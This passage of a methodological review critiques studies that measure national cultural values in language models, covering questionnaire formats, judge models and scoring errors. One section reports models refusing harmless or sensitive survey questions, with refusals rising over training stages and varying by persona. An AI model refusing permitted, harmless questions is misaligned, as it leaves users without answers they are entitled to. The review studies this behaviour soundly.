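In a final experiment, Khan and colleagues revisited a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above others. When they offered four options, none of them neutral, GPT-4o also produced a ranking of 11 countries. When they added "No preference", it chose that every time. The ranking could still reflect a weak preference that appears only when there is no neutral option, but a report that omitted the second result would badly mislead readers.

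Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers who run such evaluations register their methods in advance and try to break their own results. They do not conclude that the evaluations are worthless. Their evidence against stability is strong, but the evidence on extrapolation applies equally to people, and the steering test leaves the size of the failure uncertain.

### When a consistent habit looks like a value

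Consistent answers don't prove a preference either, because a bias can also be consistent. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) tested 56 models on questionnaires and tasks about personality and risk. Some questionnaires pair statements such as "I worry about things" with opposites such as "I keep my cool".

On a scale from 1 to 5, a worrier might answer 4 and 2 to these statements. Half the difference between the answers is 1, which places the person one step above the midpoint on worry. A model that answers 4 to both shows no lean on worry. Its average answer is one step above the midpoint, which measures its tendency to choose high numbers.

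Among 20,993 people, those who scored high on one kind of statement tended to score low on the other, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. Models that scored high on one kind tended to score high on the other as well, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.81. Meyer and colleagues calculated that response habits explained 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models and 9 to 16 per cent of those between people.

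Hofstede's formulas partly protect against this, since subtracting one answer from another cancels a habit that shifts both equally. But on balanced questionnaires, which also cancel the habit, models' answers to questions about the same trait hardly correlated with one another, while people's still did. A VSM score could likewise be free of the habit and still contain little information about values. Meyer and colleagues did not test cultural values or personas, so this remains a warning about default scores.

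### What averaging can repair

People are inconsistent too. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and five models the same altered instructions for judging texts. Both changed their judgements when the labels changed, but reversed labels and typing errors affected people less than the models. When a human survey gives every country the same form, a shared order effect largely drops out of the comparison, and a model test can use the same method.

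Averaging a model's answers across questions reduces noise. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found that models gave the same answer to an identical question only 70.5 per cent of the time. But when it averaged each model's answers to 35 questions that appeared in more than one questionnaire, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.915 across 50 models.

It matters what the tester averages over. Suppose answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 between wordings and 0.3 between runs of one wording. With W wordings and R runs of each, the standard error of the mean is

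√(0.5²/W + 0.3²/(WR))

Running one wording 50 times gives an error of 0.50, which shifts the dimension score by 20 points when it occurs in the nervousness question. Running ten wordings five times each also takes 50 calls but reduces the error to 0.16, or about 7 points. A calculation by Žatuchin, which Didenko and colleagues cite, also suggests that extra runs add little, since going from one run to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

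*Beyond Marginal Distributions* reversed the scale for half of its samples and converted the answers back before averaging. *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for giving questionnaires to models, automates such reversals, random ordering and paraphrasing. But if a model always picks the first option on a five-point scale, its converted answers are 1 in one order and 5 in the other, and the average of 3 looks like a moderate opinion. Testers should therefore report the result for each order as well as the average.

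Models' rankings may be steadier than their scores. Didenko and colleagues found that 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept a similar order across changes of subject and role, even when scores moved by more than 20 per cent of the scale. The 11 models they also tested in Russian and at a second temperature kept a similar order across those changes too. However, the researchers never reversed the order of the options in the main test. The second option counted towards the score in 129 of the 141 cases where they could identify which one did. A model that tends to choose the second option would keep its high rank throughout, so part of this stability could be position bias.

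Newer and larger models are steadier in some respects. After Rupprecht and colleagues reversed the options, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same distribution of answers on 69 per cent of questions, while the smallest Llama model did so on none. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because the small Mistral 7B gave the same distribution on 68 per cent. In Meyer and colleagues' tests from spring 2026, proprietary models such as GPT-5.4 had weaker response habits than open-weight models, but stronger ones than the average person.

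Newer and larger models are not always more stable. Nguyen and Ahmad found GPT-4o noisier than the smaller GPT-4o mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was fairly reliable overall, but its answer about homosexuality changed in 25 of 29 rewordings, usually by a small amount. An older study, *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found that the personality scores of larger and more recent models shifted more when the models were given ten questions at once instead of one. A tester should therefore check each new model and compare its answers when the VSM questions are sent separately and together.

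A practical design presents the options in both orders, uses at least five wordings including the official one, covers two languages, and runs each combination a few times. The tester computes the dimension scores for each combination and reports their range. If a model's uncertainty avoidance score varies by 40 points across equivalent versions, the tester cannot tell from its average whether the model is closer to Saudi Arabia or the United States.

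## Asking the same questions without fixed answers

Without answer options, a model can hedge, explain itself or decline to take a side, as it can in ordinary use. A person or program then has to match each answer to an option before it can be scored with Hofstede's formulas. Kabir and colleagues tested five models with and without answer options: GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1, all released by early 2025. They used the 24 value questions of the VSM 2013 and ten from the World Values Survey (WVS), and compared the answers with human data from Bangladesh, Germany and the United States. They later added the Philippines for four of the models. They concluded that models align better with cultures when they can answer freely, and that closed surveys are inadequate for judging them.

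Their formats follow Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, and their method of turning free text into numbers follows Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*.

### One question in four formats

Every prompt began with the persona of a married 52-year-old man from Berlin, Dhaka or New York, with higher education and an upper-middle-class background. The table shows what followed for the VSM question about colleagues, which counts towards the masculinity dimension.

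| Format | What the model gets |
|---|---|
| Fixed options | "Having pleasant people to work with is", then five options from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance) |
| Reversed options | The same words, with 1 for very little or no importance and 5 for utmost |
| Free text, clear stance | A request for its opinion on the statement "For the Germans, having pleasant people to work with is of utmost importance", and the instruction to take a clear stance |
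| Free text, unconstrained | The same statement, with an invitation to "feel free to express yourself" |

The last two prompts remove the answer options and also change the question. In the fixed format, the model rates how important something is, while in the free-text formats it gives its opinion of an extreme answer supplied in the prompt. Naming the Germans also turns a question about one man's ideal job into a claim about a nation. The paper does this inconsistently, since its illustration names the Germans but its full list of VSM statements leaves the nation out.

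In that list, the extremes alternate through the first 14 questions, which affects the scores. For example, pleasant colleagues are "of utmost importance", interesting work is "of very little or no importance", and being consulted by the boss is "of utmost importance".

### Turning free text back into a number

GPT-4o mapped the free-text answers to the closed options, although it was also one of the five models under test. It received a closed question and a free-text answer, and returned the number of the best-fitting option, or 0 if none fitted. Two of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and put the accuracy at 0.957. On 100 unconstrained answers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 agreed with a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

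To check such mappings, Vera Pichardo (2026) had models place 69 short human-written answers on a five-point scale in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*. Wightman and colleagues let models answer without a set format in their European study, then used fixed rules to extract the options from the answers.

| Study | What did the mapping | Choices | Answers checked | Correct |
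|---|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | GPT-4 | Agree, disagree, neither | 200 | 99–100% |
| Bravansky and colleagues | GPT-4 | Two options or none | 100 | 98% |
| Wightman and colleagues | Fixed rules | Survey rating scales | 127 | 97.6% |
| Kabir and colleagues | GPT-4o | Five points for the VSM, various for the WVS | 200 | 95.7% |
| Vera Pichardo | GPT-4o | Five points | 69 | 83% |

It is easier to decide whether a text agrees with something than whether it expresses a 1 or a 2. A sample full of clear cases also raises the percentage. Most of the 127 answers in the European study were refusals or invalid, and rules can easily identify those.

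Two judge models can agree and both be wrong. Vera Pichardo had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 345 answers, each meant to express a given rating, then had Claude and GPT-4o rate them. They gave the same rating 86 per cent of the time, but both rated the texts too low on average, by 0.23 and 0.15 of a point. Claude's error was near zero for texts at the ends of the scale but averaged 0.66 of a point for texts meant as a 2, so the subtractions in Hofstede's formulas would not fully cancel it. An error of 0.66 on the thrift question alone would move the long-term orientation score by 26 points.

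A different type of judge might not make these errors. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) introduced a method that compares the answer with five sample sentences, one for each point on the scale. A separate model converts all the texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the rating depends on which samples are most similar to the answer. In Vera Pichardo's tests, this method removed most of the average bias but was less accurate, placing 67 to 77 per cent of the human-written answers correctly. It placed only three of the nine answers about importance correctly, and 14 of the 24 VSM questions are about importance.

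A judge can't recover information that is missing from an answer. For example, a model's output might contradict the claim that interesting work is of very little or no importance without specifying whether such work is moderately important or of utmost importance. The judge then has to guess among the remaining four options.

### What free text changed

For the VSM, Kabir and colleagues computed rank correlations across the six dimensions within one country. These correlations depend on the arbitrary constants C, as an earlier section explained, so they are poor evidence of alignment in any format. They can still show how changing the format affected the results. The table averages the reported correlations over the five models.

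| Country and prompt language | Fixed options | Reversed options | Clear stance | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Germany, English | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Germany, German | −0.41 | −0.23 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Bangladesh, English | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Bangladesh, Bengali | 0.38 | −0.12 | −0.36 | −0.22 |

Kabir and colleagues report that the free-text formats came out best in 66.67 per cent of comparisons, which corresponds to 20 of 30. Two of the four formats are free text, so by chance they would come out best in half. Free text came out best in all five American comparisons, and these are counted twice because English is both the common language and the American native language.

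Free text had hardly any advantage in the other 20 comparisons, which were for Germany and Bangladesh. It gave the highest positive correlation in ten of them, and fixed options, in either order, did so in eight. In the remaining two, no format gave a positive correlation.

For the original three countries, only free text produced significant within-country correlations, and only three remain once the repeated American results are removed. Those three are out of 100 distinct correlations, and with that many tests at the 5 per cent level, we would expect a few significant results even if the models' answers were unrelated to the countries' cultures. The added Philippine data contain two more starred results, both 0.83 for DeepSeek-R1, but these fall short of the 0.89 needed for significance with six dimensions.

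The large American gain still needs an explanation, and the alternating statements offer one. Suppose a model regards all 14 items as equally important. With fixed options it gives the same number each time, so these questions add nothing to any dimension. In free text, it agrees that pleasant colleagues are of utmost importance, and the judge records a 1. It rejects the claim that interesting work is of very little importance, and the judge, unsure how far the rejection goes, records a 2. If the judge treats all 14 statements this way and the other ten answers are all 3, the formulas give these scores with every constant at zero:

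| Dimension | Score from the wording alone | Older published US score |
|---|---|---|
| IDV | 0 | 91 |
| IVR | 35 | 68 |
| MAS | 0 | 62 |
| UAI | 0 | 46 |
| PDI | −35 | 40 |
| LTO | −40 | 26 |

The two columns have a rank correlation of 0.82, within the range of 0.66 to 0.89 that the five models reached for the United States in free text. The imaginary model has no information about Americans. Its score comes from a pattern in the questionnaire that happens to lower the two dimensions on which the United States scores lowest. Whether this happened in the experiment depends on the mapped answers to individual questions, which the paper does not list. Rerunning the experiment with the extremes swapped would also test this.

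Comparing countries on one dimension at a time avoids this problem, because the pattern is the same for every country. Kabir and colleagues also did this, but with only three countries. They count a perfect ranking as statistically significant, though a random ordering of three countries has a one in six chance of being perfect. The free-text formats produced 14 perfect rankings out of 60, and the closed formats produced seven. Random orderings without ties would produce about ten.

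The results differed by dimension. On long-term orientation, the average correlation rose from 0.27 with fixed options to 0.97 in unconstrained text. On uncertainty avoidance, it fell from 0.57 to −0.30, and to −0.75 when the model had to take a clear stance. Three countries are too few to establish either change, but these results don't suggest that free text improves the measurement on every dimension.

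The WVS results favour free text somewhat more, but some of them are unusable. Of the 20 scores for prompts in Bengali, 15 exactly repeat the English scores, shifted one column to the right. GPT-4o's English scores for fixed options, reversed options and a clear stance (85, 61.89 and 81.89 out of 100) reappear in Bengali under reversed options, a clear stance and unconstrained text. All five models show the same shift, so this is almost certainly a copying error. The paper partly relies on these figures to claim that fixed options rarely perform best in a country's own language.

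Excluding the Bengali scores and the repeated American ones, free text scores higher than fixed options in 14 of 20 comparisons on the WVS measure that gives partial credit for near misses. The clearest gain is for Germany with German prompts, where all five models scored higher in unconstrained text than with fixed options, averaging 79 against 63. With English prompts, Germany averaged 72 in unconstrained text, 69 with fixed options and 60 in free text with a clear stance, so the two free-text formats differed more from each other than unconstrained text did from fixed options. These scores come from ten questions, several of which were also turned into extreme statements, such as "Abortion is always justifiable."

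### Why free text did worse in Bengali

The Bengali results for the VSM differ from the English ones. Nine of the ten free-text correlations are negative, whereas all five with fixed options in their original order are positive. Kabir and colleagues noticed that the models often gave little detail or reasoning in Bengali, and suspected that they had been trained on too little Bengali text. Short, vague answers give the judge less information, which would affect the free-text results more than those from numbered options.

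Kabir and colleagues tested this idea with Filipino, another language with relatively little training text, and considered it confirmed. The support is weak, since only two of the eight free-text correlations in Filipino were negative, at −0.03 and −0.20. German has plenty of training text, and its free-text correlations were near zero. They took this as a sign of a wider tendency to reason from English-language assumptions.

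Models can also do worse in a local language when they answer on rating scales instead of in free text. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models survey questions with rating scales for 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered agreement with the human averages by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nearly every model did worse, including those built for Arabic. They could not tell whether this came from weak command of the language or weak knowledge of the culture, and the same uncertainty applies to the Bengali results.

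### Removing the options or making room to think

Röttger and colleagues studied political opinions rather than national values, using models that are now old. They used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. When they listed the options but did not require the models to choose one, none of the ten models gave a valid answer to more than about three quarters of the statements, and three of the four GPT versions gave no valid answers.

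They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about each statement, again telling the models to take a side. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements when choosing an option but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model shifted from disagreement to agreement on any statement. This one-way shift suggests a general tendency to agree in one format or disagree in the other, so neither set of answers can be taken as the models' real opinions.

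The models were only slightly more consistent in free text than when choosing from options. Small changes of wording or setting made GPT-3.5 contradict itself on 13 statements in free text and 23 when it chose options, while Mistral did so on 10 and 14. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) describes a similar result by Shen and colleagues, who found that free generation and two probability-based methods were all sensitive to small changes in the prompt. The values these methods measured were also only weakly related to how the models behaved in situations where those values mattered.

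Bravansky and colleagues added a condition that the other two studies lack. They asked GPT-4o to answer 72 two-option questions from international surveys as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. It answered in three formats: it gave only an option number, explained its reasoning before choosing, or wrote free text for settings such as a radio show or a magazine. The table shows how similar its answers were to people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

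| Country | Number only | Reasoning, then an option | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| China | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Japan | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| India | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Reasoning before choosing a fixed option did at least as well as free text in all four countries. The differences are small and most of the confidence intervals overlap, but the pattern suggests that the answer options are not the main problem. Any advantage free text had over a bare number may have come from letting the model write before answering. A tester can allow that and keep the five options, which also avoids the need for a judge.

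The free-text scores also omit the 29 to 40 per cent of answers that the judge could not classify. That share was at most 5 per cent when the model reasoned and then chose an answer. If the omitted answers concerned the most divisive questions, the remaining ones would look closer to people's views than the full set would.

A fairer test of Kabir and colleagues' conclusion would change one thing at a time. The tester could ask "How important is it to you to have pleasant people to work with?" in every condition. The model would first choose from options and answer with only a number, then choose from options after reasoning, and finally answer without options. If the test must use statements, each needs two versions, one for each end of the scale. People should also check a sample of the mapped answers in every language.

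### When the answer takes no side

In Kabir and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o could not match about 5 to 7 per cent of the free-text answers for Germany and the United States to any fixed option. It matched every answer for Bangladesh and the Philippines. Most of the unmatched answers were about the importance of God or the acceptability of abortion. One left the decision about abortion to the woman, in consultation with her doctor and loved ones. Kabir and colleagues think these answers accurately reflect secular societies that value personal autonomy, and they point out that fixed options would have hidden this.

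Some of these answers express a value. Leaving abortion to the woman is a liberal position, and a human reader might well place it towards the "justifiable" end of the scale. The zero then reflects the judge's difficulty in scoring the answer rather than a refusal to take a side. But zero is also the code for replies that an AI has no opinions, from which we learn nothing about Germany.

Such disclaimers are common when prompts name no nationality. Röttger and colleagues examined 100 invalid answers to prompts of this kind. Of these, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, 63 contained arguments for both sides, and only six were refusals to answer. German or American values can hardly explain this. A simpler explanation for hedging about God and abortion is that companies train assistants to be cautious on controversial subjects.

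The secular reading also fits the differences between countries poorly. In Bravansky and colleagues' free-text condition, the share of unclassifiable answers was 29 per cent for the United States, 31 for Japan, 32 for India and 40 for China. If secular values produced such answers, India's share should not be higher than Japan's. However, the questions were different, and the gap between Japan and India is only one percentage point.

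Zahraei and colleagues provide more direct evidence for the effect of training, though they used rating scales instead of free text. The instruction-tuned models refused 12.4 per cent of harmless questions and 23.9 per cent of sensitive ones, such as those about homosexuality or religious tolerance. The models were answering for countries such as Algeria, Iraq and Saudi Arabia, where the secular reading predicts few refusals. In one open model, OLMo 32B, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9 to 19 to 36 per cent over three successive training stages, while the accuracy of the answers it gave changed little after the first increase. The countries and questions stayed the same, so the training must have caused the rise.

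The researchers also measured the probabilities that models assigned to the answer options when they refused to answer. On sensitive questions, these probabilities matched human averages slightly better than the answers models gave freely (0.718 against 0.690). A refusal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the relevant information. Asking a model how an average person from the country would respond, instead of telling it to be that person, reduced refusals and improved accuracy, but also made the answers less varied than people's.

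Refusals can follow the opposite pattern from the one Kabir and colleagues propose. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B declined to complete a questionnaire about abortion for 8 to 10 per cent of 627 personas, most often when the persona was young, less educated, more religious or non-White. No other model in that study refused for any persona. *From Anger to Joy* (2025), a study of how models attribute emotions to people of different nationalities, found the most refusals for personas from the Asia-Pacific region, notably Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Afghanistan. Llama 3.2 produced most of the refusals, and GPT-4o mini never refused. How often models refuse depends heavily on the model and the task. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), refusal rates under persona prompts ranged from 0 to 87 per cent for judging offensive language but never exceeded 13 per cent for a logic task.

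Safety training is therefore the better general explanation, but it does not alone explain why there were no unmatched answers for Bangladesh and the Philippines. The models may have learned a simple stereotype of the devout Bangladeshi, which made a firm answer easy to write, but no equally simple stereotype of what Germans think about God. If that explains the difference, the firm answers would be as suspect as the hedged ones.

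A tester can separate these possibilities better by coding disclaimers, two-sided answers and clear positions as different categories, and by repeating each question without naming a country. Free-text answers from people would also help, since Kabir and colleagues had only people's numerical answers and could not check whether Germans hedge the same way. The dataset behind *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* pairs people's answers to 24 Hofstede items with statements they wrote, in the language they chose, about their own values and those of their culture. These statements are not tied to individual questions, so they could show how people in different countries write about values, but not how many Germans would decline to say whether God matters to them.

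## Scoring free text from scenarios, advice and debate

Kabir and colleagues removed the answer options but kept Hofstede's questions. Other researchers drop the questions too. They use the definition of a dimension to write situations in which someone has to act or give advice, then infer from the model's answer which end of the dimension it favours.

One such situation, for power distance, makes the model a new employee in a meeting. An experienced senior leader presents the plan for the coming year, and the employee notices a problem with it. The model has to say whether it would speak up, and why. A test of this kind takes five steps:

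1. Write situations in which the two ends of a dimension lead to different actions.
2. Put them to the model and collect the answers.
3. Define what counts as a high and a low answer.
4. Have people or a judge model score each answer by that definition.
5. Have people rate a sample of the same answers and, ideally, have people in several countries respond to the same situations.

### Nine dimensions in two formats

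The meeting example comes from LLM-GLOBE, which Karinshak and colleagues based on GLOBE, the nine-dimension survey of managers. They tested four American models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini) in English and four Chinese models (Ernie 3.5, Ernie 4.0, GLM-4 and Qwen-14b) in Chinese. The results are from 2024, and all eight models are now old.

The closed format used 75 GLOBE items with answers from 1 to 7. Each prompt first assigned the model the role of an entry-level employee, a middle manager or an executive in one of 163 combinations of industry and company type. That makes 75 × 3 × 163 = 36,675 prompts, and each model answered every prompt three times.

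The open format had 900 situations, 100 for each dimension. The researchers wrote ten per dimension and had GPT-4 write the other 90. In one, the model has to say whether an employer should base bonuses on merit or pay the same amount to everyone in the same role, and briefly explain why. Four judge models then rated each answer from 1 to 7. Under their rubric, a 4 means the answer shows no preference, a 5 means it leans slightly towards the high end of the dimension while acknowledging the other side, and a 7 means it fully endorses the high end.

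The table shows the average scores alongside GLOBE's scores for people in the two countries. Institutional collectivism means sharing resources and acting collectively, and in-group collectivism means pride in and loyalty to one's family or organisation. Humane orientation means encouraging people to be kind and fair.

| Dimension | Closed: US / Chinese models | Open: US / Chinese models | People: US / China |
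|---|---|---|---|
| Performance orientation | 2.35 / 4.36 | 4.53 / 4.37 | 6.14 / 5.67 |
| Power distance | 3.41 / 4.70 | 2.45 / 2.53 | 2.85 / 3.10 |
| Institutional collectivism | 3.83 / 5.08 | 4.59 / 4.84 | 4.17 / 4.56 |
| In-group collectivism | 3.28 / 4.65 | 4.51 / 5.10 | 5.77 / 5.09 |
| Gender egalitarianism | 3.77 / 4.23 | 6.83 / 6.23 | 5.06 / 3.68 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 3.36 / 4.60 | 4.47 / 4.48 | 4.00 / 5.28 |
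| Assertiveness | 3.39 / 4.93 | 4.29 / 3.94 | 4.32 / 5.44 |
| Future orientation | 2.82 / 4.06 | 6.20 / 5.54 | 5.31 / 4.73 |
| Humane orientation | 2.97 / 4.24 | 6.29 / 5.27 | 5.53 / 5.32 |

The question format seems to affect the results a great deal. The Chinese models score 1.29 points higher than the American ones on power distance in the closed format, but only 0.08 points higher in the open format. In the meeting scenario, both GPT-4 and Ernie 4.0 would raise the problem tactfully and at a suitable moment.

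Karinshak and colleagues conclude that the open answers represent the models' values better than the closed scores do. They suspect that the closed scores partly reflect how models tend to use the scale, since GLM-4 averaged above 5 on all nine dimensions. Removing GLM-4 lowers the Chinese models' average on power distance from 4.70 to 4.12, which eliminates nearly half the gap on that dimension.

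### Which end of the scale was high

A more basic problem is that some closed scores may be reversed. The paper's sample item for uncertainty avoidance states that a company stresses orderliness and consistency, even at the expense of experimentation. Agreement indicates high uncertainty avoidance, but the prompt defines 1 as "strongly agree" and 7 as "strongly disagree". To make high numbers mean high uncertainty avoidance, the researchers would have to subtract each answer from 8. The paper treats 7 as high on every dimension, describes no such reversal, and says that the numerical answers need no further steps.

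Many other items have the same direction. In GLOBE's list of items about society, 1 is the high end for every item on uncertainty avoidance, performance orientation, assertiveness and humane orientation, and for eight of the ten on power distance. For most of the gender egalitarianism items, 1 is the low end. LLM-GLOBE's sample item refers to an organisation but otherwise matches one on this list.

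The published scores look as if nobody reversed them. At face value, the American models' 2.35 on performance orientation means that they strongly oppose rewarding performance, which Americans value at 6.14. Subtracting the models' score from 8 gives about 5.7. The same correction turns their 2.97 on humane orientation into 5.03, close to the human 5.53. Across the nine dimensions, the American models' closed scores have a rank correlation of −0.72 with Americans' scores. GLOBE's scores have no arbitrary constant, so this correlation avoids the main flaw in the same calculation with Hofstede's dimensions. The researchers' code may include a reversal step that the paper omits, but then it would be hard to explain why the published scores still appear reversed.

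If every power distance item needed reversing, the American models would score 4.59 and the Chinese ones 3.30, making the American models the more hierarchical group. Some items probably don't need reversing, and the correct figures can only be calculated from the answers to each item. Until someone does that, the drop in the gap from 1.29 to 0.08 is not good evidence that removing the answer options removed a bias.

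The two formats also cover different things. The sample item is about what an imaginary company is like, while the meeting question is about what the model would do. GLOBE separates such questions, and the human scores in the table appear to come from its items on how a society should be. An executive can report that power is concentrated at the top without approving of it.

### Two American judges in a panel of four

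The judges were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Ernie 4.0 and Qwen-72b. To combine their ratings, Karinshak and colleagues had people score 216 answers, which were all eight models' answers to 27 situations. The raters settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers then used 144 of these answers to fit a formula that predicts the human score:

score = 0.619 × GPT-4 + 0.433 × Claude − 0.016 × Ernie + 0.014 × Qwen − 0.372 (if the answer is in Chinese) + a constant

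The panel has two American and two Chinese judges, but the Chinese judges' ratings have almost no effect on the final score. If both Chinese judges lowered their ratings from 6 to 1, the score would change by 0.01. If GPT-4 alone lowered its rating by one point, the score would fall by 0.62.

Ernie and Qwen may have been good judges despite their small weights. When judges mostly agree, a regression can give nearly all the weight to those that follow the human ratings most closely, even if the others would do almost as well alone. Comparing each judge separately with the human raters would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only the combined result.

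The panel's neutrality also depends on the people it learned from. The raters included both English and Chinese speakers, but they settled on a single score for each answer through discussion. If they disagreed about whether a tactful objection to the boss shows respect for hierarchy, the formula was fitted only to their compromise. It would be better to have American and Chinese raters score the answers separately, without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers could then fit a separate formula to each group's ratings and see whether the comparison between models stays the same.

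GPT-4 wrote nine tenths of the situations in this test, answered them as one of the tested models, and had the largest weight in the scoring. A scoring bias toward its own style of answer could easily go unnoticed, because only 27 of the 216 answers that people rated were GPT-4's.

The correction for Chinese text changes the results more than either Chinese judge does. It lowers the Chinese models' scores by 0.372 points on every dimension, because only those models answered in Chinese. The next table shows the American models' scores minus the Chinese models' scores, with and without this correction, and the same difference for people.

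| Dimension | Models, as published | Models, without the language correction | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance orientation | 0.17 | −0.21 | 0.47 |
| Power distance | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Institutional collectivism | −0.26 | −0.63 | −0.39 |
| In-group collectivism | −0.59 | −0.96 | 0.68 |
| Gender egalitarianism | 0.60 | 0.23 | 1.38 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.01 | −0.39 | −1.28 |
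| Assertiveness | 0.35 | −0.02 | −1.12 |
| Future orientation | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Humane orientation | 1.02 | 0.65 | 0.21 |

After the correction, Karinshak and colleagues found no significant difference between the American and Chinese models on power distance or uncertainty avoidance. Without it, the Chinese models would score clearly higher on both dimensions. They would also lead on performance orientation, where the corrected scores put the American models ahead.

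The correction may be justified, since the judges could well rate Chinese text too high, but its size is uncertain. If half of the 144 answers were in Chinese and the formula's errors were as large as in the later check, the standard error would be about 0.14, so the true correction could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to −0.6. The paper's significance tests don't account for this uncertainty. The formula also assumes that the judges make the same error on all nine dimensions.

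In-group collectivism is the only dimension on which all four Chinese models score higher than all four American ones both with and without the correction. Even this result does not match GLOBE's data from human managers, in which Americans score higher than Chinese people. It is closer to the popular picture of Chinese family loyalty.

In the open format, the difference between the two groups of models has the same sign as the difference between people on seven of nine dimensions, compared with four in the closed format as published. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the open format, because guessing would produce at least seven matches about 9 per cent of the time.

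### What an R-squared of 0.882 shows

The researchers tested the formula on the 72 human-rated answers they had not used to fit it. It accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the human scores (R-squared 0.882), with an average error of 0.64 points.

The result is less impressive than it looks because most of the answers were probably easy to score. R-squared equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the human scores. With the reported mean squared error of 0.662, the variance must be about 5.6, and the standard deviation about 2.4. The largest possible standard deviation on a scale from 1 to 7 is 3, so most of the answers must have been near one end or the other.

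Karinshak and colleagues' result shows that the panel can tell which side an answer takes, but not that it can distinguish a mild preference from a strong one. If people's scores were spread evenly over 1, 2, 6 and 7, a judge that could tell only the side, and always gave 1.5 or 6.5, would reach an R-squared of 0.96. If the answers had been more moderate, with a standard deviation of 1.2, the errors that Karinshak and colleagues found would give an R-squared of only 0.54. Most of the gaps between the American and Chinese models are smaller than the average error. Averaging over 100 situations reduces random errors, but not a consistent misreading of, say, Chinese politeness.

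The check also used only about eight answers per dimension, and the random split put answers to the same 27 situations in both the fitting and the test data. Nobody rated answers to the other 873 situations.

Comparing the judges' scores with survey scores is even harder to justify. On the rubric, a 7 means that a text fully endorses one side, whereas GLOBE's human scores average many people's answers to survey items. The formula can also produce scores outside the scale. Gemini's scores on gender egalitarianism average 6.98 with a standard deviation of 0.75, which is impossible unless some of them exceed 7. The American models' score of 4.29 on assertiveness is close to Americans' 4.32, but it could just as well result from the models' tendency to mention both sides.

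### Advice that has to choose a side

In *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2024) asked five models for advice from the perspective of 36 countries. They wrote 50 requests for each of Hofstede's dimensions except indulgence, drafting most of them with GPT-3.5.

In one request, a medicine would protect the user's family, whose immune systems are weak, but it causes the user constant pain and nausea. Taking it counts as collectivist, and refusing it as individualist. The request ends with an instruction to choose a side and not to offer both.

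The answers are therefore only partly open, because the model can explain its choice freely but the score records only which of two options it chose. LLM-GLOBE let models answer more freely. In one scenario, a professor must decide whether to give a bonus point to each student who evaluates the course, or to everyone if enough students do. Qwen combined the two options, rewarding everyone if 75 per cent took part and only the participants otherwise. Kharchenko and colleagues' instructions do not allow such a compromise.

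They indicated the country in one prompt by telling the model to imagine being "proudly and thoroughly" from it, and in the other by writing the request in the country's main language without naming the country. For each model, they correlated the share of answers at one end of a dimension with the published country scores. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation among the five models.

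| Dimension | Country named | Country's language |
|---|---|---|
| IDV | 0.18 to 0.46 | −0.13 to 0.48 |
| MAS | 0.02 to 0.26 | −0.28 to 0.00 |
| UAI | 0.03 to 0.39 | −0.35 to 0.04 |
| LTO | −0.11 to 0.08 | −0.13 to 0.03 |
| PDI | −0.49 to 0.14 | −0.40 to 0.02 |

With 36 countries, a correlation needs to reach about 0.33 to be significant. The paper marks even −0.03 as significant, probably because the sample size used was the number of individual answers instead of the number of countries. By the 0.33 threshold, naming the country worked for three models on individualism and three on uncertainty avoidance. On power distance, GPT-4's correlation was −0.49, so its answers tended to be scored as less hierarchical for countries that accept hierarchy more. Either the model or the scoring got the direction wrong, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

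Long-term orientation was unlikely to produce a correlation, because more than 80 per cent of the answers favoured the long term in every language and with both methods. Both groups of models also scored well above the midpoint on future orientation in LLM-GLOBE's open format. Models may value the future highly, but planning ahead is also what a sensible adviser usually recommends, so these tests may partly measure ideas about good advice. Another request is for advice on whether children who are fighting over toys should compete or negotiate. Hardly any parent would recommend competing, even in a country with a high masculinity score.

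The choice of human scores affects one of the study's findings. Kharchenko and colleagues used the revised individualism scores, in which Japan and the United States are close together, and suggested that inaccurate training data might explain why models gave collectivist answers for Japan. Under the older scores, the same answers would have been in the right direction.

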